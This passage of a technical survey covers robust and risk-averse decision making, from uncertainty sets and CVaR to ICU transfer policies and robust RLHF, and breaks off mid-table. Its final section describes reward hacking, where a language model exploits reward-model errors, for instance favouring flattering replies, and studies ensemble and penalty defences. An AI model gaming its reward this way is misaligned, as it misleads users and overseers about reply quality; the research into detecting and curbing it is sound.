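An uncertainty set can also be too pessimistic about how often bad conditions occur. Suppose strong wind raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.25 on 10% of days, independently each day. A planner that assumes strong wind for all ten daily deliveries calculates an expected return of only 25 from the bridge, so it takes the road for 50. The chance of strong wind on all ten days is one in ten billion, and the bridge's actual expected return is 79.

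If the planner prepares for at most three windy days out of ten, its worst average for the bridge is 67, and the robot crosses. More than three windy days occur only about 1.3% of the time. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed limits of this kind in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). Sets with such limits are still one of the three special classes of non-rectangular sets that Grand-Clément covers in the 2026 lecture notes.

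The adversary's budget that Dietterich described comes from Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). In the version that Goyal and Grand-Clement use for their machine, no quantity can be wrong by more than $\tau$, and the total error across $n$ quantities can't exceed $\sqrt n\,\tau$. The square root comes from the central limit theorem, since independent errors largely cancel.

Suppose the robot has 100 deliveries to make over 100 different bridges, each with an estimated fall probability of 0.15 and a possible error of up to 0.10 either way. The bridges have an estimated total return of 550, and the roads would return 500. With no limit on the total error, the adversary could cut the bridges' return to 250. A budget of $\sqrt{100}\times0.10=1$ lets it cut the return only to 520, so the robot crosses. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges,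 their sum exceeds 1 only about 4% of the time. But if the same builder made the same mistake on every bridge, the errors would add up instead of cancelling, and this budget would be far too small.

Conditional value-at-risk becomes equally pessimistic when the risk level $\alpha$ is very small. At $p=0.05$, the bridge's CVaR is $10-1.5/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.05, so the robot crosses only if $\alpha$ is above 0.3. At 0.05 or below, every run in the tail is a fall and the CVaR is −20, so the robot would avoid the bridge however large the reward for a safe crossing. A system trained at such a level also risks blindness to success, because all the runs it learns from may have failed in the same way.

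### Averaging instead of taking the minimum

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* compares soft-robust training, which averages over the models in the set, with ordinary and worst-case training on three small problems. The first is a single choice among founding a start-up, teaching, and an option in between, with five possible probabilities of success. The second is balancing a pole on a cart, with five possible pole lengths, and the third is swinging up a pendulum, with ten possible masses.

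The results were similar in all three. The ordinary policy did best near the nominal model, but its returns dropped sharply as conditions moved away from it. Worst-case training gave steadier but lower returns. The soft-robust policy came between the two, with higher returns than the worst-case policy near the nominal model and higher returns than the ordinary policy on longer poles. The pendulum result is weaker evidence because it counts only the best 200-episode average, which makes an erratic policy look better than it is.

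The weights in these tests came from a random draw, and other draws made the policy bolder or more cautious. A designer still has to choose the weights, just as the designer of a robust planner has to choose the size of the uncertainty set. The method also applies the weights separately at each state, which makes its objective equal to the ordinary average return in a single averaged model. This keeps the amount of computation low, but bad models get extra weight only if the designer assigns it.

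### Moving patients to intensive care early

Hospitals face a version of this choice when a patient on a general ward might get worse. Moving the patient to intensive care early may prevent an emergency, but it uses a bed that someone sicker may need. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) studied the decision with records of 174,632 hospital stays, after exclusions, from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. An early-warning score, updated every six hours, placed each patient in one of ten risk groups.

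In the model, a ward patient can move to another risk group every six hours, recover and go home, die, or crash, which means needing an emergency transfer. About 48% of patients who crash die, compared with less than 7% of those transferred early, even in the highest-risk group. These rates come from hospital records rather than a randomized trial, so the benefit of early transfer is an assumption of the model.

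The policies being compared transfer every patient at or above a given risk group if a bed is free. Under conditions that the data satisfied, the best nominal policy and the best robust policy both have this form, and the robust policy never transfers fewer patients than the nominal one. The model gives an early transfer a fixed value, while the value of staying on the ward depends on uncertain probabilities, so worst-case probabilities can lower only the value of staying.

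The model has 130 transition probabilities. Their 95% confidence intervals are narrow, extending at most 0.005 below the estimate and 0.01 above it. Grand-Clément and colleagues built three uncertainty sets:

- A narrow factor-based set, in which each entry of a factor can fall by 0.0004 or rise by 0.0008.
- A wider factor-based set, whose size they estimated from 10,000 random models within the confidence intervals.
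- A rectangular set, in which each probability can be anywhere in its own interval.

The nominal policy moved patients in groups 6 and above, who make up 10.2% of all patients. For all three sets, the robust policy also moved patients in group 5, which raised the share to 27.1%.

They then simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds. Under the worst models in the narrow set, mortality was 18% to 23% higher than the nominal model predicted, depending on the policy. In the other two sets, it was 40% to 50% higher. The nominal policy was as exposed as the others. The robust policy had these results under the worst model in each set:

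| Uncertainty set | Mortality | Intensive-care beds occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow factor-based | 5.11% | 73.95% |
| Wider factor-based | 5.83% | 76.70% |
| Rectangular | 6.40% | 77.80% |

In the narrow set, starting transfers at group 5 instead of group 6 raised worst-case bed occupancy from 71.9% to 74.0%. The study doesn't report how many deaths this would prevent, but its sensitivity analysis allows a rough estimate. As the researchers increased the assumed benefit of recovering after an early transfer, the robust policy moved more patients. Its worst-case mortality fell from 5.73% to 4.78%, while occupancy rose from 71.9% to 75.4%. That is about 2.7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients for each percentage point of added occupancy. At this rate, the lower threshold would prevent five or six deaths per 1,000 patients if the worst case were true.

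In the rectangular set's worst case, the adversary lowers the chance of recovery and raises the chance of death in all ten groups at once, which Grand-Clément and colleagues consider unlikely. This set also gave the odd result that moving the three sickest groups early would *reduce* the number of occupied beds.

They defend the other worst cases as consistent with the data, and even claim that those within the confidence intervals are as likely as the nominal estimate. The second claim goes too far, since values at the edge of an interval are usually less likely than values near its centre. Some values also lie outside the intervals, including 5 of the 130 probabilities in one worst case from the narrow set and 20 in one from the wider set. In 20 random models drawn from within the intervals, mortality never differed from the nominal prediction by more than 8.8%. Twenty draws could still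 miss a larger rise that occurs in up to about 14% of such models. They are also a poor test of what would happen if a common cause, such as a severe flu season, made many of the probabilities worse together.

### Choosing how much to pay

Defenders of robust planning reply that losing some return is intended, like paying an insurance premium. This argument is most convincing for irreversible losses, such as a patient's death. Grand-Clément and colleagues accept that the worst case may be unlikely, but argue that a hospital should still know how bad the results could be, and that physicians should decide which risks are acceptable. But the argument doesn't justify a badly shaped uncertainty set, like the one in the island example, where the robot loses a point by protecting against something that can't happen.

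A trade-off curve shows users how much nominal return they would give up for a better worst case. The planner finds the best policy for each of several budgets, risk levels or sets of weights, and plots its return under the nominal model against its return in the worst case. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make, with an estimated fall probability of 0.1 that could be as high as 0.25. Taking the road every time returns 50. Each delivery made over the bridge instead adds 2 to the nominal return and subtracts 2.5 from the worst case. An operator who needs at least 40 in the worst case can therefore use the bridge four times, for a nominal return of 58. In the machine problem, a similar comparison would show that giving up the first 0.72 points of nominal return added only 0.16 points of protection.

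The hospital's curve plots mortality against bed occupancy for each threshold. Suppose managers want average occupancy to stay below 72%. Based on the nominal curve, they would start early transfers at group 5, but the worst-case curve shows that occupancy could then reach 74.0%. To stay below the limit even in the narrow set's worst case, they would have to start at group 6. With a limit on beds, the cautious choice is to move fewer patients early, whereas the robust policy without that limit moved more. Moving only the riskiest tenth of patients is an easier choice, because it reduced mortality without a significant increase in occupancy, even in the factor-based worst cases.

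## What happens when the modelled uncertainty is wrong

A robust planner's guarantee covers only the models in its uncertainty set. If the set for the bridge contains fall probabilities from 0.05 to 0.15, the robot crosses. But if the true probability is 0.20, crossing averages 4, which is worse than taking the road. A set that leaves out the true environment is misspecified. The mistake is hard to spot in advance because the calculation is correct for every model the planner considers. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) state that a set can account for a deviation when somebody can quantify its size.

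### How the truth ends up outside the set

Designers often base the size of an uncertainty set on the amount of data, which accounts only for estimation error. If engineers run 10,000 simulated crossings and count 1,000 falls, a 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 0.094 to 0.106. This interval is for falls in the simulator, and more simulation will narrow it without bringing it any closer to the probability of a fall on the real bridge. Li and colleagues note that the radius of the usual ball around a nominal model depends on whether the designer wants to cover estimation error or a difference between training and deployment. Their own sets, built from several models, are large when the models differ and small when they agree, even if they agree because they share a mistake.

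A larger radius doesn't always fix a badly centred set. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example with a camera that loses contrast. The nominal distribution describes the grey levels in the faded photograph. Its KL divergence from the true picture is 5.05, but its divergence from a picture too dark to show much detail is only 2.33. Any KL ball large enough to include the true picture also includes the dark one, so the planner has to prepare for both.

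The uncertainty set can also cover variation in the wrong quantity. *RobustRLlib* tested a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Under the largest change in gravity, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance, but under the strongest image blur it kept only 33%. The blur altered the images by just 13%, while a brightness change altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A designer who judged disturbances by their size would therefore have prepared for the wrong one. In another test, on a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright only about a quarter of the time when their commands took effect late.

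Another common error is to assume Gaussian noise when extreme errors are more frequent. Financial firms learned from the stock market crash of October 1987 and the collapse of the US savings and loan industry that such catastrophes were much more likely than a normal distribution implied (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015, *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*). A chance-constrained planner that converts risk limits into Gaussian safety margins has the same weakness. The table shows how those margins perform if the errors have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ but follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example.

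| Intended limit | Gaussian safety margin | Actual failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33\sigma$ | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | $3.09\sigma$ | 0.64% |
| 0.01% | $3.72\sigma$ | 0.38% |

The error grows from small to very large as the limit becomes stricter. Cutting the intended limit by a factor of 100 reduces the actual risk by less than a factor of four.

### Too few failures, or failures from another time

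Estimating the tail from data avoids the Gaussian assumption but requires enough recorded failures. Suppose 1% of crossings end in a disaster worth −1,000 and the rest return 10. At $\alpha=0.05$, the true CVaR is −192. If engineers estimate it from 100 recorded crossings, they have a 37% chance of seeing no disasters, which gives an estimate of 10. They have a 37% chance of seeing one, which gives the right answer, and an 18% chance of seeing two, which gives −394.

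Optimization makes these errors worse because it favours plans that happen to show few losses in the data. Caccioli and colleagues analysed this for portfolios that minimize CVaR. If one asset beats another at every date in the sample, even by luck, the optimizer can buy the first and bet against the second without limit, since the combination never lost money in the sample. The advantage may vanish or reverse in the next sample. They calculated that an accurate result would require unrealistically large amounts of data for any reasonable number of assets. Averaging over a larger share of the outcomes didn't solve the problem. These calculations assumed Gaussian returns, and in simulations heavier tails made the estimates worse.

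A robot that chooses between a few routes can't place unlimited bets, so its errors should be less extreme, but it still has few failures from which to estimate risk. One option is to fit a curve to the moderately bad outcomes and extend it to the rarer ones, using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. In a portfolio problem, *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) found that this did substantially better than using the observed worst outcomes directly. The method assumes that the rarest outcomes continue the pattern of the less rare ones. This may hold for gusts of wind, but a record of ordinary falls can't be used to predict a fall caused by a cracked support.

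A different problem with collecting data for longer is that the environment may change in the meantime. Caccioli and colleagues point out that old financial records reflect different companies, regulations and economic conditions. Robots change too, and OpenAI's block-turning policy did much worse on the altered hand a year later. Some planners allow for change from the start. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) lets transitions and rewards vary over time, but only within a fixed distance of the nominal model.

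### Events with a probability of zero

Some sets exclude an event however large the designer makes them. The adversary in CVaR can only multiply probabilities, by up to $1/\alpha$, and Godbout and Durand note that multiplying can't change a probability of zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst return possible under the nominal model, which is −20 for the bridge. If the bridge could also collapse and destroy the robot, but the model didn't include that event, no choice of $\alpha$ would account for it.

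KL sets have the same limit. The divergence of a distribution $p$ from the nominal distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an outcome with $q_i=0$. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore leaves that outcome at zero.

The limit matters most when the nominal distribution is a list of observations. If the true distribution is continuous, like a river's water level, a KL ball around the observed values contains it with probability zero, according to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). Deep reinforcement learning methods such as *DR-SAC* (2025) use KL balls around the nominal next-state distributions. In a simulator without random noise, each action leads to one next state, so the exact ball contains only the nominal model. Any robustness the policy gains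 must then come from noise that the designer adds or from the method's approximations.

Giving every conceivable disaster a small probability means none has probability zero, but the result depends on the probabilities chosen. If the model gives a collapse a probability of 0.0001, CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$ weights it as if that probability were at most 0.002. The true probability of an event that nobody has observed could easily be higher.

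### Moving probability to new outcomes

A Wasserstein set limits how much probability the adversary moves *and* how far it moves. The distance between two distributions is the lowest total cost of turning one into the other:

$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d(i,j),$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the probability moved between outcomes $i$ and $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between them. Suppose the river was 2 metres deep on every recorded day. A KL set allows only that depth. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.1 also allows a depth of 5 metres with a probability of up to 3.3%, or 12 metres with a probability of up to 1%. In the photograph example, the true picture is 30.7 from the faded one and the dark picture 84.0, so a Wasserstein ball can include the first and exclude the second.

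When all distances are finite, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give some probability to any outcome. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) presents this as an advantage for rare events. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) makes a similar case for learning policies from data. A total-variation set, such as the one in RFQI, limits how much probability the adversary moves but not how far.

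| Set | Can it add an outcome that the nominal model rules out? | What limits the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | No | The factor by which any probability can grow |
| KL | No | The average logarithm of that factor |
| Total variation | Yes | The amount of probability moved |
| Wasserstein | Yes | The amount moved times the distance |

However, a Wasserstein set needs a distance that reflects what could plausibly happen. If damage grows with the square of the flood's depth but the distance grows only in proportion to depth, the adversary can make the average damage arbitrarily large by moving a tiny probability to an absurdly deep flood. The planner must also know the payoff of a crossing at 5 metres, which records from 2-metre days don't show. The set is also limited to outcomes that the model's variables can describe. If the model has a variable for water depth but none for ice, the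 set can include an unprecedented flood but not an icy road.

A system that practises only in its training environment also can't learn what to do in states that never occur there, and total-variation changes can take it to those states. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this the curse of support shift in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. They proved that for any learning algorithm there is a problem in which the total loss over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at least of order $\rho HK$, where $\rho$ is the amount of probability that can move. The loss per episode therefore doesn't shrink with practice. The difficulty disappears if designers can start the simulator in any state or have recorded data from the states missing from training.

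Lu and colleagues make learning possible again by assuming that rewards are never negative and that there is a state from which even the best robust policy earns nothing more. The adversary can do no worse than send the robot to that state, so the robot doesn't need to learn about other unfamiliar states. This assumption fits some problems, such as inventory control with an emergency state that ends normal operation. But they show that the resulting problem is equivalent, in a suitable sense, to one with a set that only limits how much each probability can grow, which takes the unfamiliar states back out of the calculation.

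### Whether caution carries over to unmodelled errors

Dietterich explained that CVaR is equivalent to planning against an adversary and concluded, "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" The equivalence theorem supports this for errors that multiply existing probabilities within a budget. The broader claim that caution about known errors also protects against unknown ones needs experimental evidence.

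In some experiments, training for one kind of disturbance also helped with another. On Chow and colleagues' grid map, a policy that kept away from obstacles to allow for stray moves also avoided most crashes after the obstacles shifted. The hopper trained with EPOpt coped with varied masses even when its mass had been fixed in training. *RobustRLlib* compared 14 robust and 2 standard methods under 44 disturbances. Domain randomization, which aims to protect against changes in physics, did best under those changes and also when actions took effect late. A method trained against corrupted observations did best when either observations or actions were corrupted.

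Such benefits are hard to predict, though. Among methods that learn from recorded data, the best performer depended on the kind of disturbance. Results also varied with the task and the exact disturbance. According to the benchmark, the shift a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict where it does best, so a designer can't infer from a method's purpose which unplanned changes it will handle.

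Robust methods also protect less as conditions move further from those in training. In *RobustRLlib*, their lead over standard methods fell from 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels to 5.1 at the most severe. When several disturbances occurred together, the strongest robust method trained by interaction and the strongest trained on recorded data each dropped below half their normal score. Delay alone cut a simulated hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls over if it reacts late.

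Good performance under a disturbance doesn't guarantee safety either. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy trained with domain randomization matched the 99.6% task performance of SPiDR, a method designed for safety. SPiDR stayed within the joint stress limit in 84% of episodes, but the domain-randomized policy never did.

A system that abstains when its confidence is low can still misclassify inputs its model doesn't cover. Dietterich describes a computer vision system trained to sort stream insects into 54 groups, which meant it assigned every leaf, twig or unfamiliar bug to one of those groups. The researchers tried making it abstain whenever its confidence was low. At the threshold where it rejected familiar insects and accepted novel objects at equal rates, both error rates were still above 20%.

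Caution about a modelled danger seems to carry over to an unmodelled one when the same behaviour helps against both. Keeping extra distance from a wall protects a robot against a gust of wind, an inaccurate map and a slow motor. Taking the road protects the robot against falling from the bridge but exposes it to ice.

### Making a failure limit allow for model error

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the failure probability to stay below $\Delta$ for every distribution in a set. With a KL set, this is surprisingly easy to impose. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) credits Hu and Hong with proving in 2013 that a single constraint of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary one with a different limit. For a radius of $r$, the planner applies a stricter limit $\Delta'$ to the nominal model, chosen so that

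$$\Delta\log\frac{\Delta}{\Delta'}+(1-\Delta)\log\frac{1-\Delta}{1-\Delta'}=r.$$

At $r=0.0207$, a 10% limit becomes 5% and a 1% limit becomes about 0.05%. An existing planner can use the new limit without further changes.

The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is within the chosen radius. Such tests also miss any failure to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. Strict limits need a nominal model that is accurate far into its tail, where data are scarcest.

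### Updating the set from data

Designers can also let data from the target environment correct the set. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, do this before the policy ever acts there:

1. Collect data in the original simulator and in a slightly randomized version.
2. Train a policy and several networks that estimate its return. Training pushes the estimates to be accurate on the original data and to disagree on the randomized data.
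3. Measure how much the estimates disagree on a small set of recordings from the target environment.
4. If they disagree too much, widen the randomization, continue training and measure again. Otherwise, deploy the policy.

Danesh and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated robots and a four-legged robot. If disagreement between the networks never falls far enough, the designer has a useful warning that they may be randomizing the wrong quantity and should stop. The method assumes that the recordings represent the conditions the robot will meet and that low disagreement means the policy is ready, but networks can agree on a wrong answer. Since the check happens before deployment, it doesn't detect later changes.

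Updating during use can track such changes, but the system has to decide how quickly to discount old data. Suppose engineers have recorded 40 falls in 400 crossings, and then the bridge deteriorates until $p$ is 0.20. After 40 more crossings with 8 falls, an estimate from all the data is still only 0.11. An estimate from the latest 40 crossings is 0.20, but it is much less precise. Methods that update during use, such as the one by Derman and colleagues, also need the system to keep testing its options, because a robot that always takes the road learns nothing about the bridge.

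### A pessimist with a very large set of models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to avoid failures that the designers can't describe. Their idealized agent starts with a class of world models, which could include every environment that a computer can simulate, and gives each a prior probability. At every step, it updates these probabilities and selects models, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case return across these models is highest. If a human mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero, the agent lets the mentor act.

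The main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot's first bridge crossing. The true environment $\mu$ has a twin $\mu_E$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's observations before $E$ cannot distinguish the two, so their relative probability stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. If the mentor crosses and rewards continue, that rules out the twin, and the agent may cross later.

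The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment and $c_E$ is the probability of the twin relative to it. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$. A period of acting under the mentor's control first could raise the probability of the true environment and so reduce the pessimism required.

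Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. However, the model class must contain the true environment and its twin for every event the designers want to avoid. The designers no longer have to list the dangers, but the agent's models must be able to represent them. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't prevent the mentor from causing a disaster. The calculation is intractable except for very simple model classes, so the design remains theoretical, though others might approximate it.

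### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that no model a computer can handle will describe the physical world exactly. In their framework, a hypothesis therefore gives a set of possible distributions for each action instead of just one. A household robot, for example, could have fairly precise probabilities for how objects move but only loose limits on what people might do. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set each time, and can even change in response to the robot's past behaviour.

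The learner doesn't know which hypotheses are true, in the sense that the environment always stays within their limits. Its performance measure is regret, which compares its total reward over $T$ rounds with the best guaranteed reward under a true hypothesis $M$:

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

where $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward that $M$ allows for action $a$. For the worst environment consistent with $M$, the regret per round shrinks towards zero in the problems they solve.

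For the bridge, suppose one hypothesis is that $p$ never exceeds 0.15 and another is that it never exceeds 0.30. Under the first, crossing guarantees 5.5, and under the second, taking the road guarantees 5. If $p$ varies unpredictably between 0.05 and 0.15, both hypotheses are true, and the learner's average eventually reaches at least about 5.5. If $p$ is 0.20, only the second is true, and the average eventually reaches at least about 5. The learner thus recovers from the error that the planner with the fixed set could not recover from, and it does so without needing a hypothesis that gives $p$ exactly.

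The guarantee still requires at least one hypothesis to be true. If $p$ sometimes reaches 0.40, both are false and the guarantee no longer holds. Adding a looser hypothesis that allows this restores it, but a hypothesis that allows almost anything guarantees very little. The benchmark can also be lower than the true value. If $p$ is always 0.05, crossing is worth 8.5, but the theorem guarantees only 5.5 unless the class contains a tighter hypothesis that is also true.

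For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy proved that total regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. Running four times as many episodes therefore halves the average regret per episode, provided the system can survive its early losses. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve similar regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies repeated choices in a related setting, where the learner must also discover the set and its regret is measured against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

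## Risk-averse and worst-case training of language models

When a language model adds a word to a text, the next state is certain to be the old text with that word at the end. A robust MDP guards against wrong transition probabilities, so it offers little benefit when a model writes a single reply. The reward is still uncertain, because it often comes from a second model that learned from human judgments and can be wrong. Prompts and the random choice of words also vary between runs, so a chatbot with a good average score can occasionally write something that does serious harm.

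The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, divide into three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good text. This model then writes pairs of replies, people choose the better reply in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximize

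$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the first step. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, since the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

### Planning for the worst reward function

Researchers tried accounting for uncertainty about the reward in robots before they tried it in chatbots. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, because designers have certain environments in mind and their reward may make no sense in others.

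The test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and targets. The designer rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training map has no lava, but 5% of the cells in the test maps are lava. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive through the lava.

A robot that uses inverse reward design asks which reward functions would approve of the behaviour that the designer's reward produced in training. If $\tilde\phi$ describes that behaviour (how much dirt and grass the robot crossed, for example), a reward function with weights $w$ gets the probability

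$$P(w\mid\text{designer's reward})\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(b\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $b$ measures trust in the designer and $Z(w)$ corrects for reward functions that approve of everything. Training says nothing about lava, so functions that differ only in their weight on lava stay as likely as they were before. The robot samples several functions $w_i$ and picks the route $\xi$ that solves

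$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{i}\;w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose the sampled weights for a lava cell are +10, 0 and −10, and a shortcut over one such cell saves 4 points. A robot that plans for the average weight, 0, takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst sampled weight goes around because losing 10 points would outweigh the 4 saved.

In the experiments, planning for the worst case kept the robot out of the lava far more often than taking the reward literally did. This worked even when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Results were worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could misclassify lava as a target.

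The robot did best when it assumed the worst reward function separately at each step. A rectangular set produces the same pessimism, which may not match any single reward function. It helped here because the robot had only a limited sample of functions, and perhaps none of them gave a low reward for every kind of terrain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold and suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

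### Several reward models instead of one

A language model in training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its score keeps rising while its replies get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

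For example, suppose four of the five models give a flattering reply a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give an honest reply 0.8. The flattering reply ranks higher by mean score, 1 to 0.8, but the honest reply ranks higher by lowest score, 0.8 to −3.

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the training labels because people often disagree about which reply is better. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 replies per prompt, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gains appeared under all three rules, so a large part of the benefit came from having five models. Of the three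 rules, only the mean led to over-optimization, and it did so only with noisy labels.

Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Optimizing the lowest score reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using preferences from real people. They repeated the expensive pretraining stage five times because models that share pretraining tend to share mistakes. In one test, a language model wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original model in 85.3% of cases when a single reward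 model chose, 87.3% when the ensemble members shared their pretraining, and 90% when they were pretrained separately.

All members of the ensemble shared some errors. After the model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Taking the minimum over the ensemble can't correct these shared errors, which make the ensemble a misspecified uncertainty set in robust planning terms.

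Taking the lowest score also did worse overall than the other rules. Human choices reveal only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt. If one model's scores are always ten points below the others, it supplies every minimum and the other four have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier faced the same problem in Lavaland and got the best results by fixing the value of the training behaviour at zero.

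### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. An adversary may change the distribution of scores for a reply but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence. The resulting worst case is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is an entropic risk measure, like Howard and Matheson's exponential objective. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. The flattering reply scores 0.90 at $\beta=20$, still above the honest reply's 0.8, but only 0.52 at $\beta=5$.

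If the scores have a Gaussian distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. This approximation can be too harsh. The five scores for the flattering reply have a variance of 4, so at $\beta=0.25$ it gives −7, although no reward model scored the reply below −3. Using the minimum score instead ignores the other four. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's own $\beta$, which avoids tuning another parameter, but they report no experiments. They also warn that with five reward models the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

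Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their network, and methods that average the members' parameters into a single model.

A different approach lowers the score of unusual replies, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies. The prediction error tends to be large for unusual replies, so they subtracted it from the score. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

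| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% when it had fewer answers to choose from, so adding more answers made it worse. The penalty prevented most of that loss. But on the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining the two, so the results partly reflect a poor reward model. A preference for typical answers would also help less where the best answer is unusual.

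*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model conservatively on recorded data, which keeps it close to its starting point, can amplify reward hacking when training continues on the model's own new outputs. This happens when the reward model has to score unfamiliar outputs. The finding challenges the common assumption that conservative training makes the later stage safer.

### Training on the lowest-scoring replies

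Chaudhary and colleagues address rare bad outputs by adding CVaR to the last step of RLHF. Their method follows the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues, learning from every reply in a batch at first and gradually narrowing to the worst fraction $\alpha$. It passes the selected replies to ordinary PPO, which compares them with a predicted value rather than the VaR, so the updates only approximate the CVaR gradient.

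The experiments tested two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on continuing film reviews in a positive tone and continuing online text without toxicity. Tail scores are averages over the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Model | Tail score, ordinary RLHF | Tail score, risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
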